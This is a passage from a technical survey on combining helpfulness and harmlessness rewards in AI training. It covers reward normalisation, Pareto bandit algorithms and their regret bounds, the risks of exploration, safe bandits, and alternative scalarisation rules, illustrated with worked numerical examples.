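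As a side effect, normalising the sum changes how strongly each prompt affects training, because the divisor differs between prompts. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) derives this effect for rewards of 0 or 1. It can matter when prompts compete for the same parameters, but it does not change which response to a given prompt ranks highest.

### The case for separate normalisation

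The main argument for separate normalisation is that a plain sum favours whichever reward varies most. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that when the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage is proportional to its standard deviation. They trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, rewarding accuracy and readability separately. Under GRPO, a Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model avoided difficult Japanese by replying in simple English.

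Separate normalisation raised both scores slightly, to 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. An AI judge preferred the resulting translations to the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO's. This is good evidence that an unscaled sum can sacrifice one objective. Separate normalisation also makes the advantages independent of each reward's units, so multiplying every harmlessness score by ten no longer changes them.

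Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that normalising the sum of the rewards discards information. Suppose a group has two responses and two rewards that can each be 0 or 1. If one response earns neither reward, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO normalises each reward separately, so earning both gives twice the advantage of earning one. It then rescales all the advantages in the training batch together.

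*BalCapRL* (2026) raises the same objection as Gu and colleagues to ties in a weighted sum, and shows that separate normalisation usually breaks them. But if the weights are correct, tied responses are equally good, and separate normalisation breaks the tie according to how much the other sampled responses happen to vary. In an example from *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GRPO scores two responses equally, while GDPO ranks the less correct one higher.

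The experimental results are mixed, and most concern mathematics, code or tool use. Liu and colleagues report that a small model trained with GDPO scored 29.4% on a hard mathematics test, compared with 23.1% when trained with GRPO, and gave fewer overlong answers. Jiang, Song and colleagues pursued the same two aims with a different model and compared several methods.

| Method | Average accuracy | Answers within the length limit |
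|---|---|---|
| Normalise the sum | 39.0% | 96.4% |
| Normalise each reward | 38.8% | 96.2% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 99.9% |

GDPO's accuracy fell below the untrained model's 25.8%. Normalising the rewards separately cannot fully explain this, because without GDPO's final rescaling it did almost as well as normalising their sum.

DVAO, the best method in the table, multiplies each weight by the standard deviation of its reward. This cancels the earlier division and leaves a single divisor per prompt, so DVAO ranks the responses to a prompt as the original weighted sum does. CorrGRPO also keeps that order and changes only the divisor. Hu and colleagues report that CorrGRPO improved the balance between usefulness and security in AI agents, and improved results on code and tool use.

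Comparing each score with the group's average causes another problem when a method uses the comparison to discard responses. *GD²PO* (2026), which includes experiments with helpfulness and safety rewards, drops any response that is above average on one reward and below average on another. In the pyrotechnics group, it would drop the full answer and the refusal and favour the careful partial answer. In the cleaning group, it would drop every response, leaving nothing to train on. In *GPDPO*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this filter on tool-use rewards by holding a response fixed and enlarging its group from 4 to 64 responses. The decision to keep or drop the response changed in 16% of cases with two rewards and 27% with three.

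Wang and colleagues adjust the weights over time instead, reducing the weight on any objective whose average score in the training batch is close to its maximum. This improved accuracy in most of their mathematics tests, but it could make responses less harmless. If most prompts are benign, average harmlessness might be 0.95 while average helpfulness is 0.60. Under the simplest version of their rule, equal starting weights would become 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.11 for harmlessness, and the model would learn to answer the rare pyrotechnics prompt in full.

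A developer can put two rewards on a comparable scale without using a new factor for every prompt. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes a version of GRPO that divides by a single standard deviation, calculated over all the responses in a training batch. Doing this separately for helpfulness and harmlessness would stop the more variable score from dominating, while keeping the same trade-off on every prompt in the batch.

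## Learning online: algorithms, bounds and the cost of exploration

Given the average scores of every response, a system could keep its contextual Pareto regret at zero by maximising any weighted sum of them with positive weights. A learner has to estimate those averages from the responses it has already given. Most algorithms deliberately try responses whose scores are still uncertain. When one of the scores is harmlessness, that means sending users responses that may be dangerous.

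### Pareto UCB1

Drugan and Nowe proposed the standard algorithm, Pareto UCB1, in the 2013 paper that introduced Pareto regret. It ignores context, so it suits a single prompt that keeps recurring. After trying every arm once, it repeats three steps:

1. For each arm and each objective, it adds a confidence width to the average score so far. Arms with fewer tries get a larger width.
2. It finds the estimated front, which contains the arms whose optimistic scores no other arm's optimistic scores dominate.
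3. It picks one of those arms at random, with equal chances.

In the version that Gutowski and colleagues use, the width is

√( 2 log( *t* × (*D* × *F*)^¼ ) / *N* ),

where *t* is the number of rounds, *D* the number of objectives, *F* the number of arms that look Pareto optimal on their averages alone, and *N* the number of times the learner has tried the arm. Suppose the pyrotechnics prompt has come up 2,000 times, with the invented counts below, and the estimates happen to equal the true averages.

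| Response | Tries | Estimated scores | Width | Optimistic scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 600 | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.16 | (1.06, 0.36) |
| Careful partial answer | 600 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.16 | (0.66, 0.66) |
| Refusal | 700 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.15 | (0.25, 1.05) |
| Careless answer | 100 | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.40 | (0.70, 0.50) |

The careless answer has the worst record but has been tried the fewest times. Its optimistic helpfulness estimate is higher than the partial answer's, and its optimistic harmlessness estimate is higher than the full answer's, so no other answer dominates it. The algorithm has a one in four chance of giving it next.

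About two dozen more careless answers would narrow the width enough for the partial answer to dominate. The width also grows slowly with *t*, so the algorithm occasionally gives the careless answer again. If the estimates stay close to the true averages, it will do so roughly 650 times in a million rounds. At a gap of 0.2 each, that is a Pareto regret of about 130, or 0.00013 per prompt. Tekin and Turğay give the general result that the algorithm's Pareto regret grows only as log *T*.

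*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, a 2021 survey, notes that Pareto UCB1 beat the scalarised versions in Drugan and Nowe's own experiments.

Even after learning the scores, the algorithm does not settle on one response. Drugan and Manderick (2015), in *Exploration Versus Exploitation Trade-off in Infinite Horizon Pareto Multi-armed Bandits Algorithms*, explain that exploitation in this setting means using all Pareto optimal arms equally often, so on the pyrotechnics prompt about a third of users would keep getting the full answer.

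Suppose the recipe prompt keeps recurring with two possible responses, a good answer and a refusal, which always tie at 1.0 for harmlessness. The response with fewer tries has the larger width, and therefore the higher optimistic harmlessness. The refusal returns to the estimated front whenever it has been tried less often than the answer, so Pareto UCB1 would refuse about half of all recipe requests forever, with zero Pareto regret.

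### Learning from similar prompts

Pareto UCB1 would have to start again with each new prompt, and few prompts recur word for word. Turğay and colleagues' algorithm, Pareto Contextual Zooming, instead assumes that similar prompt–response pairs get similar scores. It needs a known distance between any two pairs, and their average scores on each objective can differ by no more than that distance. If two pairs are 0.05 apart, their average harmlessness scores can differ by at most 0.05.

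The algorithm covers the space of prompt–response pairs with regions called balls, and keeps average scores for each ball. It starts with one ball that covers everything. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The algorithm observes the prompt and finds the balls that contain possible responses to it.
2. For each ball and objective, it takes the average score and adds an allowance for having few samples and another for the ball's radius, since pairs in a large ball can differ more. It lowers the result if the scores of another ball imply a tighter limit.
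3. It keeps the balls whose optimistic scores are not dominated, and picks a response at random from among them.
4. It updates the averages. Once a ball's sampling allowance is no larger than its radius, further samples would help little, so the algorithm creates a ball of half the radius around the latest pair.

The balls therefore become small only where responses look good, and the algorithm puts little effort into distinguishing bad responses from each other. How much this helps depends on the Pareto zooming dimension, *d*ₚ, which comes from counting how many pairs with a Pareto gap of at most 12*r* can lie at least *r* apart. The dimension is 2 if halving *r* roughly quadruples the count, and 3 if it multiplies the count by eight.

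Turğay and colleagues prove that their algorithm's Pareto regret grows no faster than about *T*^((1+*d*ₚ)/(2+*d*ₚ)). They also show that no algorithm can do much better in general, because when every objective has identical scores, the problem is an ordinary contextual bandit, for which an almost matching lower bound was already known.

Halving the average loss per prompt takes 16 times as many prompts when the dimension *d*ₚ is 2, and 4,096 times as many when it is 10. This is why Lu and colleagues call the bound almost linear for *d*ₚ = 10.

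The theorem's constants are also large. After 100,000 rounds with two objectives, its upper bound on regret is above 700,000 for any value of *d*ₚ, even though regret cannot exceed 100,000 when scores lie between 0 and 1. The theorem describes how regret grows in very long runs, but it guarantees nothing useful for a run of 100,000 rounds.

Turğay and colleagues tested the algorithm on two objectives, averaging 100 runs of 100,000 rounds each. Prompts and responses were numbers between 0 and 1. The algorithm's Pareto regret was only 17.1% lower than that of choosing at random. It was 3.61% higher than that of Contextual Zooming, an older algorithm that used only the first objective.

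That last result is less surprising given that a response's Pareto gap never exceeds its loss on any single objective. Turğay and colleagues acknowledge that learning one objective generally involves a smaller zooming dimension. Their algorithm's advantage was variety, as it chose almost equally often from six sections of the front, while Contextual Zooming strongly favoured the section that was best on the single objective it optimised.

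### Scores that depend on features

A stronger assumption about the scores gives faster learning. Lu and colleagues describe each arm with a list of *d* numbers, called features. For an AI system, these would describe a response together with its prompt. Each objective has its own unknown coefficients, and the average score is an increasing function of the sum of the features weighted by those coefficients, as in logistic regression. Because all responses share the same coefficients, the score of one provides information about all the others.

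The MOGLB-UCB algorithm updates its estimate of the coefficients after each response without storing the history, and keeps a region of plausible coefficients around the estimate. A response's optimistic score on an objective is the highest that any coefficients in the region would give it. The uncertainty is small for a response that resembles earlier ones, even if the learner has never given that exact response. As in Pareto UCB1, the algorithm then picks one of the undominated responses at random.

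Lu and colleagues prove that Pareto regret grows roughly as *d*√*T*, the same order as the best result for one objective. They state the theorem for a set of arms that stays the same from round to round, but the proof doesn't seem to require this.

Lu and colleagues tested the algorithm with five objectives, 5, 10 or 15 features, and four times as many arms as features. Over 3,000 rounds and ten trials, it had much lower Pareto regret than Pareto UCB1, an equal-weight scalarised UCB and a Thompson sampling method. None of those three uses features, so the test mainly shows that features help when the model is right. They also tuned the size of the confidence region, which the theorem does not allow for.

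Park and colleagues use Thompson sampling, which explores using randomness instead of a confidence width. The learner draws coefficients from a distribution centred on its estimate and acts as if they were true. Coefficients vary more between draws when the learner has little data about them, so it sometimes rates uncertain arms highly and tries them.

The proof requires a reasonable chance that an arm's sampled scores are optimistic on every objective at once. If a single draw of coefficients per objective gives a 15% chance for each, the chance for four objectives together is only about 0.05%. MOL-TS therefore draws several sets of coefficients per objective and uses each arm's highest score on that objective. In this example, ten draws per objective raise the joint chance to about 42%. With two objectives, six draws are enough for the theorem.

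MOL-TS then picks an arm at random from the estimated effective Pareto front. Its effective Pareto regret grows roughly as *d*^(3/2)√*T*, and so does its ordinary Pareto regret, which is never larger. The features may change in every round, as they would with new prompts. In a test with 50 arms, five features, four objectives and 10,000 rounds, MOL-TS had lower regret of both kinds and higher rewards on every objective than a linear version of MOGLB-UCB and a method that chose at random 5% of the time.

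### Greedy choice under random weights

All of these algorithms estimate a front in each round, which is slow when there are many arms. Ann and Oh's MOGRO algorithm avoids this step. It starts with a short exploration phase, whose length grows only as log *T*, to collect some information about every feature. It then draws random weights in each round and picks the arm with the highest weighted sum of estimated scores, with no bonus for uncertainty.

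Greedy choice normally risks settling on a mediocre arm and never learning about better ones. Ann and Oh show that having several objectives can prevent this. If the best arms for different objectives have different features, a learner that keeps switching between them collects varied data without deliberately exploring. A version that takes the objectives in turn instead of weighting them randomly has regret of the same order, so the learning does not depend on randomness.

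The proof that effective Pareto regret grows roughly as √*T* needs two conditions. First, for every objective, and for slight variations of it, some arm must score close to the highest value the model allows. Second, the objectives' coefficients must point in enough different directions to cover all the directions in which the arms' features vary.

With only helpfulness and harmlessness, both conditions are very restrictive. Two sets of coefficients span at most two dimensions, so a response's two average scores would have to determine all its features. Even in the most favourable case, some response must reach about 98.6% of the maximum on each objective. If the maximum is 1, the scores of 0.9 for the full answer and the refusal are too low.

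MOGRO did very well in Ann and Oh's experiments. In one test with 50 arms and 1,000 rounds, it had the lowest regret of the methods compared and took 0.30 seconds, against 19 seconds for the UCB method and 27 for MOL-TS. That test had five objectives and five features, and a larger one had ten of each, so the results are weak evidence of how MOGRO would perform in a system with two scores and hundreds of features.

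The table compares the guarantees of the five algorithms, leaving out logarithmic factors except where they are the main term.

| Algorithm | Setting | Main assumptions | Regret measure | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto UCB1 | Fixed arms, no context | Stable average scores | Pareto | log *T* |
| Pareto Contextual Zooming | Changing contexts | Known distance that limits differences in score | Contextual Pareto | *T*^((1+*d*ₚ)/(2+*d*ₚ)) |
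| MOGLB-UCB | Arms with features | Scores are increasing functions of a linear formula | Pareto | *d*√*T* |
| MOL-TS | Arms whose features can change each round | Scores are linear in the features | Effective Pareto | *d*^(3/2)√*T* |
| MOGRO | Arms with fixed features | Linear scores, nearly ideal arms for every objective, varied objectives | Effective Pareto | √*T* |

### What a square-root bound means for each prompt

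If total regret over *T* prompts is at most *C*√*T*, the average per prompt is at most *C*/√*T*. With *C* = 10, the limit after 10,000 prompts is 1,000 in total and 0.1 per prompt. After a million prompts, it is 10,000 in total and 0.01 per prompt. Halving the per-prompt limit takes four times as many prompts.

The number of features determines how many prompts a developer must process before the guarantee is informative. Language models commonly represent text with a thousand or more numbers. If *d* is 1,000 and no gap exceeds 1, a limit of *d*√*T* falls below the trivial limit of *T* only after a million prompts, and a limit of *d*^(3/2)√*T* does so only after a billion. Real performance may be much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

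Average regret also doesn't show which prompts the mistakes fall on. A regret of 1,000 over 10,000 prompts could be a gap of 0.1 on each prompt or a gap of 1 on every tenth prompt. The learner is likely to make a disproportionate share of its mistakes on new topics, where it has the least data.

### Reaching the whole front with random weights

Random weights are useful beyond MOGRO's speed because a learner that keeps drawing new ones can find the whole effective front without computing it. Each response on that front has the highest weighted sum for some weights, and how often it comes up depends on how wide a range of weights favours it. If the helpfulness weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the pyrotechnics prompt gets a full answer 53% of the time, a refusal 47% of the time, and never the careful partial answer.

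Drawing new weights for every prompt also brings back the inconsistency between prompts. The system has a 5.6% chance of answering the pyrotechnics prompt in full and refusing the cleaning prompt, the pair of choices that no common weight supports. Drawing the weights once and using them for both prompts would prevent this.

A developer who already has a rough preference can draw weights from a narrower range. In *Multi-Objective Neural Bandits with Random Scalarization*, Cheng, Xue and colleagues (2025) let the user specify how likely each set of weights is, and measure regret under that distribution. They also replace the linear formula with a neural network for each objective. In tests of 3,000 rounds with curved score functions, the neural methods worked well and linear methods did extremely poorly. Their bound for Thompson sampling contains a factor that grows exponentially with the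 number of objectives. To remedy this, they suggest taking several draws and keeping the most optimistic, as MOL-TS does.

### Choosing several responses at once

Some systems can show or score more than one response. THV-UCB, the algorithm in Gutowski and colleagues' July 2026 paper, picks a set of *k* arms in each round and receives the scores of all of them. To choose the set, it computes optimistic scores, discards any arm that another arm almost certainly dominates, and then repeatedly adds the arm that most increases the optimistic hypervolume.

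With the true scores from the pyrotechnics example, choosing responses by hypervolume would first select the careful partial answer, which no weighted sum selects, because it covers the largest area on its own. The full answer would be added next.

Building a set this way guarantees only about 63% of the best possible hypervolume, so Gutowski and colleagues measure regret against that lower standard. For a fixed number of objectives, this regret grows roughly as √(*nkT*), where *n* is the number of arms. They tested four differently shaped fronts over 2,000 rounds, with two objectives, 36 arms and sets of three. THV-UCB finished with the highest hypervolume on all four. Its lead over the next-best method ranged from 17% on a straight front to less than 1% on a front split into two clusters.

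In a chat, showing a full answer beside a refusal does as much harm as showing the full answer alone. The method seems better suited to choosing which responses to send to human raters, who can score several for the same prompt before any user sees one.

### Learning from logs

A developer can also learn from past conversations without trying new responses. *Offline Multi-Objective Bandits* (Cheng, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for this case, OffMOB, which trains a neural network for each objective on logged prompts, responses and scores. For each response, OffMOB subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from the predicted scores, whereas an online learner would add one. A user's weights determine which response is best under these reduced scores.

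An online learner adds the width to its estimates and so tries uncertain responses, while a cautious offline learner subtracts the width and avoids them. With the counts used earlier, adding the width gave the careless answer scores of (0.70, 0.50), which put it on the estimated front. Subtracting the width gives it (−0.10, −0.30), well below the partial answer's (0.34, 0.34).

A cautious algorithm cannot make up for missing data. The theorem behind OffMOB requires that, for every possible set of weights, the system that produced the logs had a reasonable chance of choosing the best response. If that chance was at least 1 in κ, the error is at most roughly proportional to κ/√*n* for *n* logged responses. Logs from a model that refused every risky prompt contain no partial answers, so κ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

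Cheng, Lai and colleagues tested OffMOB on up to 2,000 simulated records with three objectives and 30 arms. It beat five alternatives, including a version of itself without the uncertainty allowance. The logs were favourable, since 90% of their choices were drawn at random from the Pareto optimal arms. The more worrying result is that the allowance made almost no difference to a method that applied a linear model to fixed features. Cheng, Lai and colleagues attribute this to unreliable uncertainty estimates from a model of the wrong form.

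### How well the assumptions fit AI responses

The algorithms assume that the learner sees every score for the response it gave, but users rarely provide them all. A person who clicks "thumbs up" on an answer about explosives is rating its helpfulness and perhaps nothing else. A reward model can score both helpfulness and harmlessness, and it can usually do so before the system replies. If those scores were accurate, the system could score all the candidates and choose the best without experimenting on users. Exploration is therefore worth its risks only when it can reveal something that graders cannot predict.

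Average scores must also stay the same over time. An answer that is harmless today may become dangerous when someone discovers a new use for the information, and a change in the grading instructions can shift every score at once. *Piecewise-Stationary Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandit with Application to Joint Communications and Sensing* (2023) handles scores that are stable between changes. The basic version of its algorithm averages all of an arm's past rewards, so an arm with a long good record would keep a high average for some time after it became harmful. Xu and Klabjan cover arbitrary changes by calling an arm optimal if no other arm's total reward over all rounds dominates its own. This definition makes sense for totals, but an arm that meets it can still be dominated today.

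The assumptions about similarity and features are doubtful for text. Changing one digit in a dose, or deleting the word "not", can make a safe answer dangerous while hardly changing its wording. A suitable distance measure would have to place the two answers far apart, which requires knowing in advance which differences matter. Similarly, if the linear model's features do not capture the detail that makes an answer harmful, more data would make the learner more confident in a wrong estimate.

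Delayed or hidden harm is probably the most serious mismatch. If harm takes a month to appear and the prompt comes up 1,000 times a day, the system sends about 30,000 responses before the first complete harmlessness scores arrive. The developer never learns about some harm. Suppose the recorded scores reflect only a quarter of the harm from each response. The full answer's harmlessness score then rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the partial answer's from 0.5 to 0.875 and the refusal's from 0.9 to 0.975. A system that maximises a weighted sum of these scores would answer in full at any helpfulness weight above about 0.18, but with the true scores it would do so only above about 0.47. Pareto regret would not reveal the error, because the full answer is on the Pareto front under both sets of scores.

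### The harm of exploration

Exploration in a medical trial or a chat system affects real people. Of the million people in the Pareto UCB1 example, about 650 get the careless answer because the learner needs to check it. Pareto regret counts a loss of 0.2 for each of these answers, or about 130 in total. But each one scores 0.8 lower on harmlessness than a refusal would, for a total harmlessness loss of about 520.

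Conservative bandit algorithms limit this risk by comparing the learner with a baseline, such as the model already in use. With high probability, the learner's total reward must at all times be at least a set share of what the baseline would have received. The learner uses the baseline until its total reward is high enough that even the worst outcome of an experiment would not take it below that share.

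Suppose the baseline always refuses, scoring 0.9 for harmlessness, and the developer requires the learner to earn at least 95% of the baseline's total harmlessness score. An untried response could score zero, so the learner can experiment on at most 5% of prompts until it knows more. If it needs 100 tries to establish that a new response is just as harmless and 0.4 more helpful, learning takes 2,000 prompts. Refusing the other 1,900 loses 760 points of helpfulness. With a 99% requirement, learning takes 10,000 prompts and the loss rises to 3,960 points. The loss builds up early and stops growing once the learner has found the better response.

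Like a limit on average harm, this guarantee allows the learner to offset one very dangerous answer with hundreds of safe refusals.

Safe bandit algorithms that apply a constraint in every round are stricter. They choose a response only if a cautious lower estimate of its average harmlessness is above a fixed limit, so they need at least one response that is known to be safe at the start. With a limit of 0.4 and the counts used earlier, the refusal qualifies because its lower estimate is 0.75. The careful partial answer has a true average of 0.5, which also meets the limit, but its lower estimate after 600 tries is only 0.34. It would need about 1,600 tries to qualify, and the rule doesn't allow it to be tried again before then. The system therefore keeps refusing, which loses 0.4 of helpfulness each time but has zero Pareto regret.

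When responses share features, the learner can use the results of safe responses to estimate the harm of similar ones, so the set of permitted responses can grow. Learning is slowest when the best response is close to the harm limit, because the learner must estimate its harm very precisely before using it. The protection also depends on the right features and accurate records of harm.

A developer can get many of the missing tries from raters, who judge a response without acting on it. On the pyrotechnics prompt, collecting 1,600 ratings of the partial answer would put no user at risk. But raters can score only the harm they foresee, so a harmful use that none of them thought of will be discovered only after release.

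## Other ways to combine helpfulness and harmlessness

On the pyrotechnics prompt, a weighted sum never selects the careful partial answer, because that answer lies in a dent in the Pareto front. Several other rules do select it, but most of them stop doing so when a developer applies them to average scores instead of to each response. Most also depend on something that doesn't change which response a weighted sum selects, such as where zero lies on the harmlessness scale.

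### Shortfalls from the best available scores

Tchebycheff scalarisation measures how far a response falls short of the best available score on each objective. It multiplies each shortfall by a weight and keeps only the largest result. The system then picks the response for which that result is smallest. In symbols, it minimises

max over *i* of *w*ᵢ × [ best available score on objective *i* + ι − μᵢ(*a* | *x*) ],

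where the weights are positive and add up to one, and ι is a very small positive number.

On the pyrotechnics prompt, the best available score on each objective is 0.9. The largest shortfall is 0.7 for the full answer, 0.4 for the careful partial answer, and 0.8 for both the refusal and the careless answer. The rule therefore selects the partial answer with equal weights, and also with any helpfulness weight between about 0.33 and 0.64.

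Qiu and colleagues prove that, with positive weights, this rule can select exactly the weakly Pareto optimal choices. If a weighting has only one minimizing choice, that choice is Pareto optimal. They also prove that some collection of weightings produces every Pareto optimal choice and no others. These results hold even when policies cannot randomize, so the rule can reach responses in a dent in the Pareto front.

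The word "weakly" is needed because of ties. Suppose the system could also give a clearer version of the partial answer, scoring 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness. The clearer version dominates the original, but both have a largest shortfall of 0.4, so the rule might select either. A smooth version of the formula, in which every shortfall has some effect, would rank the clearer answer higher.

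The rule also gives better control over random mixtures than a weighted sum does. If a developer judges policies by their average scores, equal weights lead to a mixture of 53% full answers and 47% refusals, and a helpfulness weight of 0.6 raises the share of full answers to 63%. The equal-weight mixture's largest average shortfall is 0.373, compared with 0.4 for the partial answer, so the rule selects the partial answer only if the developer applies it to each response.

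Qiu and colleagues' learning algorithms work only with policies that choose at random. The algorithms use a second set of weights, which shifts towards the objective with the largest weighted shortfall, and repeatedly update the policy to reduce that shortfall. Getting within ε of the minimum takes roughly 1/ε² rounds, so halving the error takes four times as many. One version explores without using preference weights and can then produce a policy for any such weights without exploring again. Qiu and colleagues leave efficient learning with fixed choices as an open question.

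The best available scores depend on which responses the system happened to sample, which is a weakness of the rule. If the shortlist contained no refusal, the best available harmlessness would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. The full answer's largest shortfall would then be 0.3 and the partial answer's would still be 0.4, so the rule would switch to the full answer. Removing a response that the system was not going to give can therefore lead it to choose a much more dangerous one.

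### Multiplying the scores

Multiplying helpfulness by harmlessness gives 0.18 for the full answer, 0.25 for the careful partial answer, 0.09 for the refusal and 0.03 for the careless answer. The partial answer ranks first because a low score on either objective lowers the product. OpenAI's safe-completion training also multiplies its two scores.

If all the scores are positive, the response with the highest product is Pareto optimal, since any response that dominated it would have a higher product. Unlike a weighted sum, a product can also rule out severe harm, because when helpfulness has an upper limit, a response with a harmlessness score close to zero has a lower product than almost any reasonable alternative.

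Multiplying every harmlessness score by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the choice of units doesn't affect the order. Moving the zero point can change it. Adding 0.2 to every harmlessness score raises the full answer's product to 0.36 and the partial answer's to only 0.35, so the full answer ranks higher.

This is a serious problem for reward models trained on comparisons, because comparisons do not determine where zero lies. Such models can also give two negative scores, whose product is positive. The rule makes more sense when graders use an absolute scale on which zero means useless or unacceptable.

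### Power means and the worst-case rule

Weighted sums and products belong to a larger family, the weighted power means:

( α₁ × helpfulness^*p* + α₂ × harmlessness^*p* )^(1/*p*), with *p* ≤ 1.

The weights α₁ and α₂ add up to one. A lower *p* puts more emphasis on the lower score. Setting *p* to 1 gives the weighted sum. As *p* approaches 0, the formula approaches a geometric mean, which ranks responses in the same order as the product when the weights are equal. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the formula approaches the worst-case rule, which counts only the lowest score. Xiong and Singh take this family of formulas from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual interests into a collective decision.

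The table applies the formula to the four responses with equal weights.

| *p* | Full answer | Careful partial answer | Refusal | Careless answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weighted sum) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Approaching 0 (geometric mean) | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Minus infinity (worst case) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

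The choice switches from the full answer to the partial answer when *p* falls below about 0.6. Setting *p* to 0.5 or 0.7 therefore leads to different answers about explosives, but few developers could say which setting matches their values.

The worst-case rule doesn't require the developer to choose *p*, but it ranks each response only by the lower of its two scores. It would rank a response scoring 0.51 on both objectives above one scoring 0.50 for helpfulness and 0.95 for harmlessness. It also requires the two scales to be directly comparable. If the developer multiplies every harmlessness score by ten, helpfulness becomes the lower score for the full answer, the partial answer and the refusal, and the rule selects the full answer.

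### Reaching a target through weighted sums

Power means are harder to optimise than weighted sums. With a weighted sum (*p* = 1), a developer can train one model per objective and combine their output probabilities for any weights, without further training. This does not work directly for other values of *p*. Xiong and Singh make it possible by setting a target and approaching that target through a series of weighted sums.

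The developer chooses a target level *c*, and the target set contains every pair of non-negative scores whose power mean is at least *c*. The method subtracts the RLHF penalty from each of the model's average scores, then tries to minimise the distance between the results and this set. Under the worst-case rule with *c* = 0.5, both averages must be at least 0.5 to meet the target. Without the penalty, a model that always gives the partial answer meets the target, one that always answers in full misses it by 0.3, and one that always refuses misses it by 0.4.

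Each round of the algorithm has three steps:

1. It averages the scores of the policies found so far.
2. It finds the nearest point in the target set. The direction towards that point supplies a new set of weights.
3. It finds the policy that maximises the weighted sum with those weights.

The final policy is an even mixture of the policies from all rounds. On the pyrotechnics prompt, suppose the algorithm starts with equal weights and no penalty. Its first policy always gives the full answer, which scores 0.2 for harmlessness. The nearest point in the target set differs only in being more harmless, so all the weight moves to harmlessness and the second policy always refuses. An even mixture of the two policies averages 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.55 for harmlessness, which meets the target.

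The algorithm satisfies a worst-case rule without ever giving the partial answer, and half its responses are still full answers to a question about explosives. Every step maximises a weighted sum, so a response in a dent in the Pareto front can appear only through the RLHF penalty or a tie.

Xiong and Singh prove a limit on how much a slightly wrong target can lower the worse of the two averages. Let *c*\* be the highest level that the worse average can reach. If the developer's target differs from *c*\* by 0.05, the resulting policy's worse average is at most about 0.12 below *c*\*.

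They also prove a bound for an online version, which estimates the weights as well as the rewards. In each round, the model produces two responses. People name the objective on which the responses differ most and say which response is better on it. Objectives that people name more often get more weight, after allowing for the size of the differences. After *T* rounds, the policy's distance from the target exceeds the smallest possible distance by at most an amount of order 1/√*T*. The constant in this bound includes powers of exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The theorem therefore gives a rate of improvement but no useful limit for a run of realistic length.

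Xiong and Singh tested an offline version of the algorithm on a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters. They trained separate models for harmlessness and helpfulness, then ran the algorithm for seven rounds. The table shows the distance from a target with *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.5, where lower is better. The alternatives combine the models' output probabilities, average their parameters, or train directly on the power mean.

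| Weights (harmlessness, helpfulness) | Projection method | Combined probabilities | Averaged parameters | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.229 | 0.808 | 0.971 | 0.555 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.051 | 0.079 | 0.666 | 1.459 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.103 | 0.078 | 1.314 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.067 | 0.800 | 0.707 | 1.004 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.184 | 1.137 | 1.153 | 1.526 |

The projection method came closest to the power-mean target in every row, but two of the alternatives maximise weighted sums instead. Direct training does aim at the power mean, but it had to treat negative rewards as zero. Xiong and Singh suggest that this removed much of the training signal.

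In a worst-case test with a target of 0.5 on both objectives, the projection method averaged 0.497 for helpfulness but 0.034 for harmlessness, far below the target. An existing method that maximises the lowest reward scored lower on both, averaging 0.393 for helpfulness and −0.135 for harmlessness.

### A minimum level of harmlessness

A developer can instead set a minimum for harmlessness and have the AI give the most helpful response that meets it. If the minimum is 0.4, only the careful partial answer and the refusal qualify, and the AI gives the partial answer because it is more helpful. If the minimum is 0.2 or less, the AI gives the full answer, and if it is above 0.5, the AI refuses.

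A developer can select any Pareto optimal response by setting the minimum harmlessness score to that response's own score. Every other response that meets the minimum is at least as harmless, so it can't be more helpful, or it would dominate the Pareto optimal response. A dominated response can be chosen only if it ties for most helpful, and the developer can break the tie by choosing the more harmless response.

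The main objection is that the limit is abrupt. A response that scores 0.39 for harmlessness is rejected however helpful it is, while extra harmlessness above 0.4 makes no difference. For example, a response scoring 0.51 for helpfulness and 0.40 for harmlessness would beat one scoring 0.50 and 0.90. The developer also needs a fallback for prompts where no candidate meets the limit.

The result changes if the limit applies only to average harmlessness. The system can give the full answer 71% of the time and refuse otherwise, which averages 0.4 for harmlessness and 0.67 for helpfulness. Always giving the partial answer averages only 0.5 for helpfulness, so a limit on the average favours the more dangerous policy.

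### Lagrange multipliers as learned weights

According to Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, Safe RLHF enforces its limit through Lagrangian relaxation. This technique replaces a constraint with a term in the objective. For a minimum average harmlessness of 0.4, the system maximises the average of

helpfulness + λ × (harmlessness − 0.4),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. Training raises λ when average harmlessness is below the limit and lowers it when harmlessness is above the limit.

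For any fixed multiplier λ, this is a weighted sum with a helpfulness weight of 1/(1 + λ). Training therefore determines the weight from the limit. On the pyrotechnics prompt, the full answer and the refusal tie when λ is about 1.14, which gives the same helpfulness weight as before, 0.467. The system answers in full when λ is lower and refuses when it is higher.

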